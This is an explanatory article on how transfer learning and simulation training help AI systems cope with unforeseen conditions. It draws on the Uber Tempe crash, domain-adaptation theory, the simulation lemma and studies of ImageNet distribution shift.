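# Transfer learning and simulation training as routes to AI that is robust in open settings

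## What open settings demand, and two proposed answers

Transfer learning and simulation training are two ways to prepare an artificial intelligence (AI) system for conditions that its developers cannot fully list in advance. In transfer learning, developers reuse what a system learned in one task or setting to improve its performance in another. In simulation training, the system practises in a computer model of the world before working in the real one. Robot builders often combine the two. Both methods clearly help with the kinds of variation that developers thought to include, but it is much less clear how far they help with situations that nobody anticipated.

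### A crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

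Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the label alternated several times between "other" (an unknown object) and vehicle, then changed to bicycle. Each change erased the record of where she had been, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label held for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. That label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk and could predict a crossing only from their steadily tracked movement. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' documents: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

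The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Everyone at Uber knew that people cross roads where they shouldn't, but the software didn't adequately represent that knowledge.

### Known and unknown unknowns

An *open setting* is one where an AI system can face situations that neither its designers nor its training data covered. A board game is the opposite. Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft Research, writing around 2017, observed that most of machine learning's recent successes had come in closed software worlds, where an agent has a single job and a nearly endless supply of training data. Robots and self-driving vehicles have neither advantage.

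The term "open world" comes from logic, where it means that a statement can be true whether or not any observer knows it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (Horvitz, 2008), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), extended the term to systems built on the assumption that their own representations and inferences are incomplete. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) divides this incompleteness into two kinds. A *known unknown* is an uncertain aspect of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly. For example, the friction of the next floor is a known unknown for a robot if its model includes a value for friction and it can plan for a range of values. An *unknown unknown* is an aspect of the world that the system's models do not capture at all. The definition is relative to the system, so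 something its engineers all know can still be an unknown unknown for the system.

Dietterich gave two reasons against building a complete model. First, it is impossible, because nobody can enumerate every precondition or consequence of an action. To start, a car needs fuel and a charged battery, but also, in the field's stock example, no potato in its tail pipe. Second, a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. The error rate of a learned model grows roughly with its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

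His own laboratory had run into the problem when it trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on test photographs, but a net dragged through a real stream also brings up leaves, twigs and other species. Because the system assigned every image one of its 54 labels, it labeled twigs as insects. The researchers tried letting it abstain when its confidence was low. At the confidence threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected over 20% of the insects it had been trained to recognize and accepted over 20% of the objects it had not.

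Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes open settings as four nested regions. The innermost contains what the task needs, the second what the system can represent, the third what the designer knows, and the outermost everything possible. The Tempe pedestrian belongs to the third region. Dietterich's example of a new object for automated cars is the Onewheel, a motorised board that balances on a single wheel. If a car was designed before the Onewheel existed, the board belongs to the outermost region, and even a diligent designer could not have included it in the training set.

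### The proposals of Horvitz and Dietterich

Eric Horvitz returned to the subject on July 17, 2017, in a keynote at a Microsoft Research summit in Redmond, Washington. His abstract, on the programme page Microsoft Research's *Faculty Summit 2017* (2017), lists several ways to cope with incompleteness and uncertainty: running a portfolio of algorithms, learning from experience in rich simulation environments, transfer learning, and learning from small training sets. Horvitz also wanted mechanisms for engaging people to find the failures and blind spots of AI systems. He calls these promising areas of research and does not single out simulation or transfer as the answer.

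According to *Microsoft Research Director*, from the trade outlet M+E Connections, Horvitz told the audience that his Tesla's Autopilot had seemed able to recognise when it was not confident enough to continue, until the car turned into oncoming traffic without warning. Another incident led him to guess that the designers "weren't thinking about the rear ends of deer."

Dietterich's address, delivered in 2016 and published the next year, contains eight ideas. The four for known unknowns all amount to optimising against an imaginary adversary with limited power to make things worse. A planner might maximise the average of its worst 10% of outcomes, for example. For unknown unknowns, he proposed detecting when a model has failed, using causal models (which carry over to a new situation as long as the causal variables stay the same), keeping portfolios of methods, and expanding the model. Simulation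 is not one of the eight ideas, and transfer appears only indirectly, in his mention of methods for adapting a model from one domain to another and his argument that a computer with experience of a greater variety of tasks would have more robust knowledge.

By 2024 Dietterich had taken that last thought further. He believed that foundation models, large models that developers train on very broad data, could represent nearly as much as their designers know. A Onewheel would still be new to such a model, but the model should have the right features to tell it apart from everything familiar. This is probably the best case for expecting transfer learning to help with the unforeseen. It remains an expectation, though, and Dietterich warned that knowledge learned this way may be unreliable.

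Kapoor worried that robots lack the large amounts of data that transfer learning and trial-and-error learning both tend to need. He saw simulation as part of the solution, because even an approximation of reality can generate useful training data, and a machine can also test a plan in a simulator before acting on it.

### How systems learn

In *training*, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. In *testing*, developers measure the model's performance on *held-out* examples, which they kept out of training to make the test fair. A good test score predicts good performance in use only if the cases the model then handles resemble those in the test. Dietterich noted that learning theory's guarantees hold only when training and test cases come from the same distribution.

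The *source* is the setting where a system learns, and the *target* is the setting where people use it. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the two in how often inputs occur or in what the right answers are. For example, snow may be more common in the target, or a hand signal that means "stop" in the source country may mean "go" in the target country.

In transfer learning today, developers most often *pretrain* a model on broad data and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on the task at hand. If they use the model in the new setting with no further training there, the transfer is *zero-shot*. In *negative transfer*, using the source data makes performance on the target worse than leaving it out, and researchers have developed theory on when to expect this.

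Robots and game-playing programs mostly learn by *reinforcement learning*. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and uses it to improve its *policy*, the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens after each action and what the agent's sensors would register. Engineers usually write simulators from the laws of physics, but a *world model*, which learns from data to predict what an agent will observe after an action, can serve the same purpose. In *domain randomization*, developers randomly vary the simulator's physics and appearance during training, so that the policy has to work across the whole range.

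### Acting on a belief

An agent in the real world almost never sees everything that matters. The standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, set it out for robots. At each time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which the agent cannot observe directly. Its sensors deliver an observation $z_t$. From the history of its observations and actions the agent maintains a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over the possible states, and the policy $\pi$ turns that belief into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

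$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In practice many robots compute no explicit belief and make do with a compact summary of their sensor readings.

A walking robot that steps onto a wet floor cannot see friction, but when its foot slips, its belief shifts toward "slippery". Belief updating handles known unknowns like this well. However, the belief assigns probability only to states that the model contains, so a situation outside the model starts with zero probability, and no observation can raise it.

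Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on which Horvitz was a co-author, worked out what follows for simulation training. They imagined a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. To an agent trained there, a road with an ambulance and a road without one look the same, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. Formally, many real states $s_{\text{real}}$ collapse into one simulator state $s_{\text{sim}}$, and that simulator state is a *blind spot* if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of them:

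$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \text{ such that } A(s_{\text{real}}, \pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})) = 1,$$

where $A$ is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 otherwise. More practice does not help, since the two situations call for different actions and the agent has no means of telling them apart. The researchers proposed instead that a person demonstrate the task or correct the agent, from which it could learn where to ask for help. That works only if blind spots go along with something the agent does register, such as the size or colour of a vehicle. There is also an awkward asymmetry in the evidence: one unacceptable action proves a blind spot, while no number of acceptable ones proves that a state is safe.

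### The reality gap and the performance gap

A missing ambulance is an extreme case of a general condition, since every simulator differs from the world. Aljalbout and colleagues keep two measures of the difference apart. The *reality gap* lies between the environments. Its main parts are the average divergence, over situations met in the real world, between the simulated and the real next state, and likewise between the simulated and the real sensor readings. The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy and is the difference between its expected returns in the two places:

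$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

A small performance gap does not by itself mean a good policy, because a robot that fails every trial in both places has a gap of zero.

The survey sorts the sources of the reality gap under four headings, each with a long list of entries. One example of each:

| Source | What simulators commonly assume | What the real robot meets |
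|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The battery plays no part | Voltage drops under load, and the motors deliver less torque than the policy counts on |
| Perception | Sensor noise is random and of constant size | A depth sensor grows less certain with range and loses data at the edges of objects |
| Actuation | Motors produce the commanded torque instantly | Electrical and mechanical lag makes fast movements late or jerky |
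| System design | Messages between components arrive perfectly | Delays and lost messages set off fallback motions that the policy never met in training |

Learning makes these errors more dangerous than they look, because a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting them. But a policy can also succeed despite a large reality gap, because its return depends only on the differences that affect its task. If it is robust to those, the simulator can be wrong about the rest. Domain randomization aims at this kind of robustness. Slow, gentle movement also helps, since it makes a robot less sensitive to errors in the modelled forces and delays. The survey also cites experiments in which a learned model that was accurate mainly near high-reward situations gave better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. Policies trained in imperfect simulators have beaten human champions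 at drone racing.

In open settings the difficulty comes earlier, when the simulation is designed. The survey's recipe for a successful transfer begins with a simulation that represents all variables relevant to the application, so the developers have to know what those variables are. The recipe ends with real-world trials, after which the developers adjust the simulator and retrain. A surprise in the first round thus becomes a foreseen variation in the second, and the final result may not show how many surprises there were. A success rate alone therefore cannot establish whether a system copes with the unforeseen. Judging each case, from image classifiers to robotaxis, also requires knowing what varied in training, what changed in use, and whether anyone had foreseen the change.

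## When learning from one setting can work in another

Learning theorists have worked out limits on how badly a transfer can go. The best-known limit applies to the simplest kind of task, deciding which of two classes an input belongs to. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the limit in its standard form. One of the paper's examples is a spam filter that learns from current users' mail and is then used for a new user. People mostly agree on what counts as spam, but each receives a different mix of mail.

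### A limit on the target error

A setting has two ingredients in this theory. One is a probability distribution over inputs, $D_S$ for the source and $D_T$ for the target. The other is a rule that gives the right answer for each input, and this rule may also differ between source and target. A classifier $h$ answers 0 or 1 for every input. Its source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the probability that it answers wrongly on a random source input, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same probability for the target. The symbol $\mathcal{H}$ stands for all the classifiers that the learning algorithm could produce, for example every way of separating two classes with a straight line. For every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

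$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the input distributions of the two settings differ, counting only differences that could matter for classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, the inputs on which they disagree have some probability in the source and some probability in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2. The joint error $\lambda$ is the source error plus the target error of $h^*$, the single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ for which this sum is smallest.

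The bound follows from three facts. First, $h$ can be wrong on a target input only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Second, by the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement can differ between source and target by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. Third, they can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

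Suppose a spam filter gets 5% of the source mail wrong, half the divergence is 0.10, and the best single filter would get 2% wrong for each group of users, so $\lambda = 0.04$. The filter's error on the new user's mail is then at most $0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19$. If half the divergence were 0.50 instead, the limit would be 0.59. Guessing at random would give an error of about 0.5, so the guarantee would be worthless, although the filter might still work well.

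Developers can measure the source error with labelled source data and estimate the divergence with only unlabelled inputs from both settings. They mix equal numbers of inputs from each setting and train another classifier to predict which setting each input came from. If it is wrong 45% of the time, the estimated divergence is $2(1 - 2 \times 0.45) = 0.2$, and half of this is the 0.10 in the example. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. Finding the best possible classifier is computationally intractable, so practical estimates tend to be too low.

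Working from a finite sample also adds a penalty to the bound:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $V$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, $V$ is three. Ben-David and colleagues tested linear classifiers of product reviews with $V$ equal to 1,601, using at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews of each type and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type. The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing what transfer depends on, and rarely for guaranteeing a particular error rate.

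No such estimate exists for $\lambda$, because measuring the target error of $h^*$ requires target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues pointed out, anyone with enough of those labels to measure it would not need to transfer a classifier. They assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible in their experiments, which used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as sources and reviews of clothing as the target. The vocabularies differ, but words of praise for one kind of product are seldom criticism of another, so one good classifier for all of them probably exists. Classifiers trained on more distant sources made more errors on the clothing reviews, as the bound implies. For books and DVDs, though, the estimated distance alone was large enough to make the bound's numerical value meaningless.

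This theory is less useful in open settings for two reasons. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from the target setting, and nobody can collect examples of a situation that has not yet arisen. The bound also limits only the average error. If an ambulance appears in one of every 10,000 camera images, misreading every ambulance adds only 0.0001 to a car's average error.

### Settings that look identical inside the model

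One popular family of methods tries to reduce the divergence directly. In a domain-adversarial network, one part of the model turns each input into a set of internal features, and another part predicts from those features whether the input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features until these predictions fail, while the model learns the source task from the same features. If this succeeds completely, the representation is *invariant*, meaning that source and target inputs have the same distribution inside the model. The source error and the divergence, which are the two quantities developers can estimate, are then both small.

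*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-dimensional example to prove that this is not enough. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 for those *below* 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either setting, so $\lambda = 0$.

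Now let the model shift every source input up by 1 and every target input down by 1. Both sets spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the divergence is zero. But the right answer for a source input is now 1 in the upper half of the interval, and for a target input it is 1 in the lower half. Whatever a classifier answers at a given point, it is right for one setting and wrong for the other. Hence, for every classifier $h$ that works from these features,

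$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) = 1.$$

A classifier with 5% error on the source has 95% error on the target, and further training on the source raises the target error. The bound still holds because the shift has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, but no one could detect this change without target labels.

A different transformation would have worked perfectly. If the model flips the target inputs as it moves them, sending each $x$ to $2 - x$, the two sets again coincide, and so do the right answers. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot distinguish this alignment from the disastrous one. The example therefore shows that successfully aligning representations, even with a low source error, is no evidence that the answers also match, though it does not prove that alignment is useless.

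Zhao and colleagues also showed that alignment must do harm when the two settings contain the classes in different proportions. Suppose half the source inputs belong to class 1, but 90% of the target inputs do. With a fully invariant representation, a classifier answers 1 equally often in both settings. It cannot match both proportions, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Their own theorem also covers imperfect alignment, though its floor is looser:

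$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_Y - d_Z\right)^2,$$

where $d_Y$ is the distance between the class proportions in the two settings and $d_Z$ the distance between the two distributions of features. (Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1, and the theorem assumes that $d_Y$ is at least as large as $d_Z$.) In this example it gives a floor of about 7%.

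They then trained a domain-adversarial network to transfer digit recognition between three image collections in which the digits occur in different proportions. In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within about ten training iterations and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source kept improving during the decline, so a developer without target labels would have had no sign that training should stop.

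### Adapting without target labels

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) collects other impossibility theorems, which apply to every method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Most of them make a favourable assumption called *covariate shift*, which means that each input has the same right answer in both settings and only the frequencies of the inputs change. One theorem shows that, even under covariate shift and with an arbitrarily small divergence, for every learning algorithm and every amount of data there is a rule for the right answers under which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more. A companion theorem proves the same result when $\lambda$ is small and the divergence is not. A learner without target labels needs both $\lambda$ and the divergence to be small, but it can check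 only the divergence.

A row of evenly spaced points, alternately source and target, shows how this can happen. Every source point has the right answer 0, and every target point has the right answer 1. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially because no point occurs in both settings. Each available classifier has a threshold and outputs 1 below it and 0 above it. Any two such classifiers disagree on a stretch of the line, and every stretch contains nearly equal shares of the source and target points, so the divergence is tiny. Yet the classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost every target point.

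The unlabelled target inputs matter too. For example, three points lie on a line, and the right answer is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The source contains all three equally often, while the target contains only the middle point and one of the ends. A linear classifier can cut the line in only one place, so it can get the middle and either end right, but not all three points. Even unlimited labelled source data would not show which end the target contains, and a classifier fitted to the wrong end would misclassify half of the target. A few unlabelled target inputs would show which end to fit.

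A more flexible classifier could get all three points right, which is one reason to expect more from large models. But flexibility can also increase the divergence term in the bound. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two intermingled sets of points that a linear classifier could not tell apart but a nonlinear one separated fairly well. The same pair of settings therefore has a low divergence for simple classifiers and a high one for flexible classifiers. A flexible model is more likely to contain a classifier that works in both settings, but it also contains more classifiers that agree on the source and disagree on the target.

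These worst-case results show that each algorithm fails on some rule, but such rules may be rare in practice. Transfer often works because the world has regularities, such as people using similar words to praise different products. But the developer has to assume that these regularities hold, because unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

### When source data do harm

Developers who have some labelled target data can choose how much weight to give it relative to the source data. Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that minimise $\alpha$ times the error on the target examples plus $1 - \alpha$ times the error on the source examples, and worked out which $\alpha$ gives the best guarantee. In an illustration based on their review data, the best choice beyond about 3,130 labelled target examples was $\alpha = 1$, which means ignoring the source data, however much there is, because more of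 it reduces random error but cannot remove the bias that comes from describing a different setting.

Past that point, using the source leads to *negative transfer*. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) gives the term a definition that researchers can test. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data and $T$ the target data. The negative transfer gap is

$$\varepsilon_T(A(S, T)) - \varepsilon_T(A(\varnothing, T)),$$

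the target error with the source data minus the target error without them, and negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. The same algorithm has to appear on both sides. Otherwise the comparison could blame the source data for a difference between two algorithms.

One experiment in the paper transfers learning from Amazon product pictures to photographs of the same 31 kinds of object taken with a single-lens reflex camera. The researchers varied the share of target training images that had labels. They tested a domain-adversarial network and a version with a "gate" that gives less weight to source examples whose combination of image and label looks unlikely in the target. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out target images. The target-only column is calculated from the published gaps.

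| Target training images with labels | Target data only | With source data | With source data and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 50.2 | 78.6 | 85.1 |
| 30% | 78.7 | 80.2 | 89.0 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 84.5 | 93.2 |

Without target labels, training on the Amazon pictures raised accuracy by over 70 percentage points compared with guessing. When half the target images were labelled, adding the same clean pictures lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 4.6 points. The loss grew to 23.2 points when the researchers corrupted most of the pictures with noise and random labels. The gate turned the loss on the clean pictures into a gain. Without target labels, it lacked the information it needed and made practically no difference, as the impossibility theorems would suggest. All the networks in the table had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled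 photographs, so the figures capture only the effect of adding the Amazon pictures.

Pretraining can also backfire. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a new model inherits some of its weights, the numbers inside the model, from an older one. In the paper's mathematical model, every example consists of a signal and random noise. Part of the signal is shared by both tasks, and the rest is specific to one of them. The new network copies a fraction of the old network's filters, starts the rest at random, and trains on the new task.

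When the old and new tasks share a strong signal, inheriting more filters helps, as does a larger or cleaner source data set. When the shared signal is very weak, starting from a well-trained old network can give worse results than starting from random weights. Long training on the source task makes the inherited weights large. With little shared signal to pick up, they mostly amplify the noise in the new task, and the network fits that noise. Yuan and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks and idealised data, which are far from a modern foundation model. The result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on broad pretraining to prepare a system for the unforeseen, because the benefit depends on how much the new task shares with the old ones, and more source data cannot make up for too little overlap.

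### Small errors in a simulator

A robot faces a problem that a spam filter does not: each action affects what it encounters next, so errors can build up. The standard result here is the *simulation lemma*, which limits a policy's performance gap. Assume that the simulator and the real world have the same states, that the agent observes them fully, and that each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. For every state and action, let the simulated reward be off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and let the simulated probability of any set of next states be off by at most $\epsilon_P$. Then for every policy $\pi$, with discount factor $\gamma$,

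$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon_P\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two returns from any starting state. The first step contributes at most $\epsilon_R$ through the reward and at most $\gamma\epsilon_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ by leading to the wrong state, since no return exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Later steps together contribute at most $\gamma\Delta$. So $\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \gamma\epsilon_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma. The denominator is squared because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can affect the rewards at every later step.

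If $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are at most 1, the highest possible return is $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. Suppose the simulator is off by 1% in both its rewards and its predictions of the next state, so $\epsilon_R = \epsilon_P = 0.01$. The reward errors contribute at most $0.01/0.01 = 1$, and the next-state errors contribute at most $0.99 \times 0.01/0.0001 = 99$. The limit on the total error is therefore 100, the entire range of possible returns, so the lemma doesn't rule out that a policy with a perfect score in this simulator would score zero in reality. With errors of 0.1%, the limit falls to 10. This limit applies to each policy separately, so if developers choose the policy with the best score in the simulator, it may fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit.

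Real policies often do far better, partly because they can recover from errors. For example, a simple walking robot earns 1 for every step on which it is upright, and its simulator leaves out falls, so its simulated return is 100. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, which makes $\epsilon_P = 0.01$. If it can never get up again, its expected return is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50. If it loses only one step's reward per fall and then carries on, its expected return is about 99. The simulator's error is the same size in both cases, and the lemma allows a loss of 99 in each because it does not account for whether the robot can recover.

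The lemma is pessimistic in other ways too. It uses the worst error over all states and actions, including those that the policy never reaches. It also treats near misses as total failures. If a simulator predicts a single landing point for a foot and is off by a millimetre, it gives the real outcome zero probability, so $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 1. Versions of the lemma that measure the distance between the predicted and actual states give more sensible limits, provided that nearby states are about equally good for the policy.

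Violations of the assumption that the simulator and the world share the same states are harder to fix. The imaginary driving simulator violates it by leaving out emergency vehicles, and an engineer could work out how much that matters only after noticing that they were missing.

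## Image classifiers trained on one collection and tested on others

Researchers have measured transfer between tasks more closely in image classification than anywhere else, mostly using ImageNet. Its standard version has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tabby cats and traffic lights. Many developers use it for pretraining, and researchers have collected new pictures of the same classes to test whether networks trained on ImageNet still recognise them.

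### Which layers a new task can reuse

Each layer of an image network computes features from the output of the layer below. In almost any network trained on photographs, the first layer learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task. The last layer has one output per class, so it cannot be reused for a different set of classes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where in the network features stop being general.

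Researchers split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network and froze them so that further training could not change them. The remaining layers started from random weights and trained on B. A network trained entirely on B classified 62.5% of test images correctly. If the new network did as well, the copied features were general enough for B. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from the B network.

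The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dipped slightly with three copied layers and fell further with four to seven. The control also lost accuracy when the cut was in the middle of the network, even though its copied features came from the same task. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit. This caused most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features that were too specific to A.

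Copying layers also did more harm when the tasks were less similar. When one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones, copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Even these features were much better than random ones, since a network with three or more layers of frozen random weights did little better than chance.

Fine-tuning the copied layers instead of freezing them removed the loss in accuracy and raised accuracy to an average of 1.6 points above that from training on B alone, even though B had about 645,000 images of its own. The control networks trained for just as long without a similar improvement, so the gain came from training on A.

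Medical imaging is a harder test because medical images look little like the everyday photographs in ImageNet. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and five conditions in chest X-rays, with over 200,000 training images for each task. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. On the retina task, ResNet-50, a standard large network, scored 96.7% with ImageNet pretraining and 96.4% without. Smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points from pretraining, and the X-ray results were mixed.

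Pretraining helped more when Raghu and colleagues trained on only 5,000 retina images, raising ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a network about a third of its size scored 93.6% without pretraining, so much of the benefit came from compensating for a network that was too large for the data. Pretraining also sped up learning, partly because of the weights' average and spread, since random weights with the same statistics sped up training too. The researchers found meaningful reuse of features only in the lowest layers, and hand-designed edge detectors worked as well as a copied first layer.

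Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so these results measure accuracy on those collections and don't show how well the networks would work at a new hospital. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reviews later evidence that ImageNet features work better on colour medical images than on grey-scale ones.

More recent work also suggests that a closely matched source can help more than a large one. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) pretrained networks on the target task's own images without labels, then trained them on labels that were partly wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, this worked about as well as ImageNet pretraining when every label was right. With 80% of the labels wrong, it gave 57% accuracy, against 34% for ImageNet pretraining and 27% for no pretraining. However, the test pictures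 were similar to the training pictures, so these results show robustness to wrong labels but don't test robustness to new conditions.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models' accuracy dropped significantly, even though the researchers had not tried to make the images harder. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

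Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity across more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on shifted images, stretching both scales near 0% and 100%. For many kinds of shift, the points fell almost exactly on a line, with far less scatter than the theoretical bounds on transfer would have allowed. On satellite images from later years, for example, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. Old and new types of model lay on the same line, and more training data or longer training only moved a model along it.

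Because of this line, a model can do better on shifted images simply by being better at the original task. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined *effective robustness* as a model's height above the line. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness is

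$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

To find $\beta$, they fitted a straight line to the log odds of a correct answer, using only models trained without any special robustness method:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Suppose $b = 1$ and $a = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. The line predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted images, or 66.7%. If the model actually scores 75%, its effective robustness is $+8.3$ points. A second model with 90% standard accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. If it scores 76%, its effective robustness is $-5.8$ points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so effective robustness alone is a poor guide to which model to use.

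For this reason, Taori and colleagues also checked whether each method made a model more accurate on the shifted data than the same model without it. Some methods did not. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

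Their main experiment covered 204 ImageNet models. Many developers had tried to make models robust by training them on deliberately altered images, but robustness to artificial changes such as noise, blur and simulated fog often carried over little or not at all to new, unaltered photographs. This is discouraging for open settings, because training on foreseen disturbances did little to prepare models for other changes. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On new collections of photographs, the best of the more accurate models was about 2 points above the line. A large collection alone was not enough, since one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

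Pretraining does not always move a model off the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones either. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained models followed the same line as other models for satellite images, but a different one for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. For models that find tumours in tissue images, there was hardly a line. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. A developer with only the familiar images could not have used accuracy to tell the good models from the useless ones.

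### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, brought a much larger gain. Radford and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it to match 400 million images from the internet to their accompanying texts. To classify a photograph, a user supplies the class names as text and CLIP picks the best match, so it can sort photographs into ImageNet's classes zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Used this way, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a later measurement on five shifted test sets that also put zero-shot CLIP well above the line.

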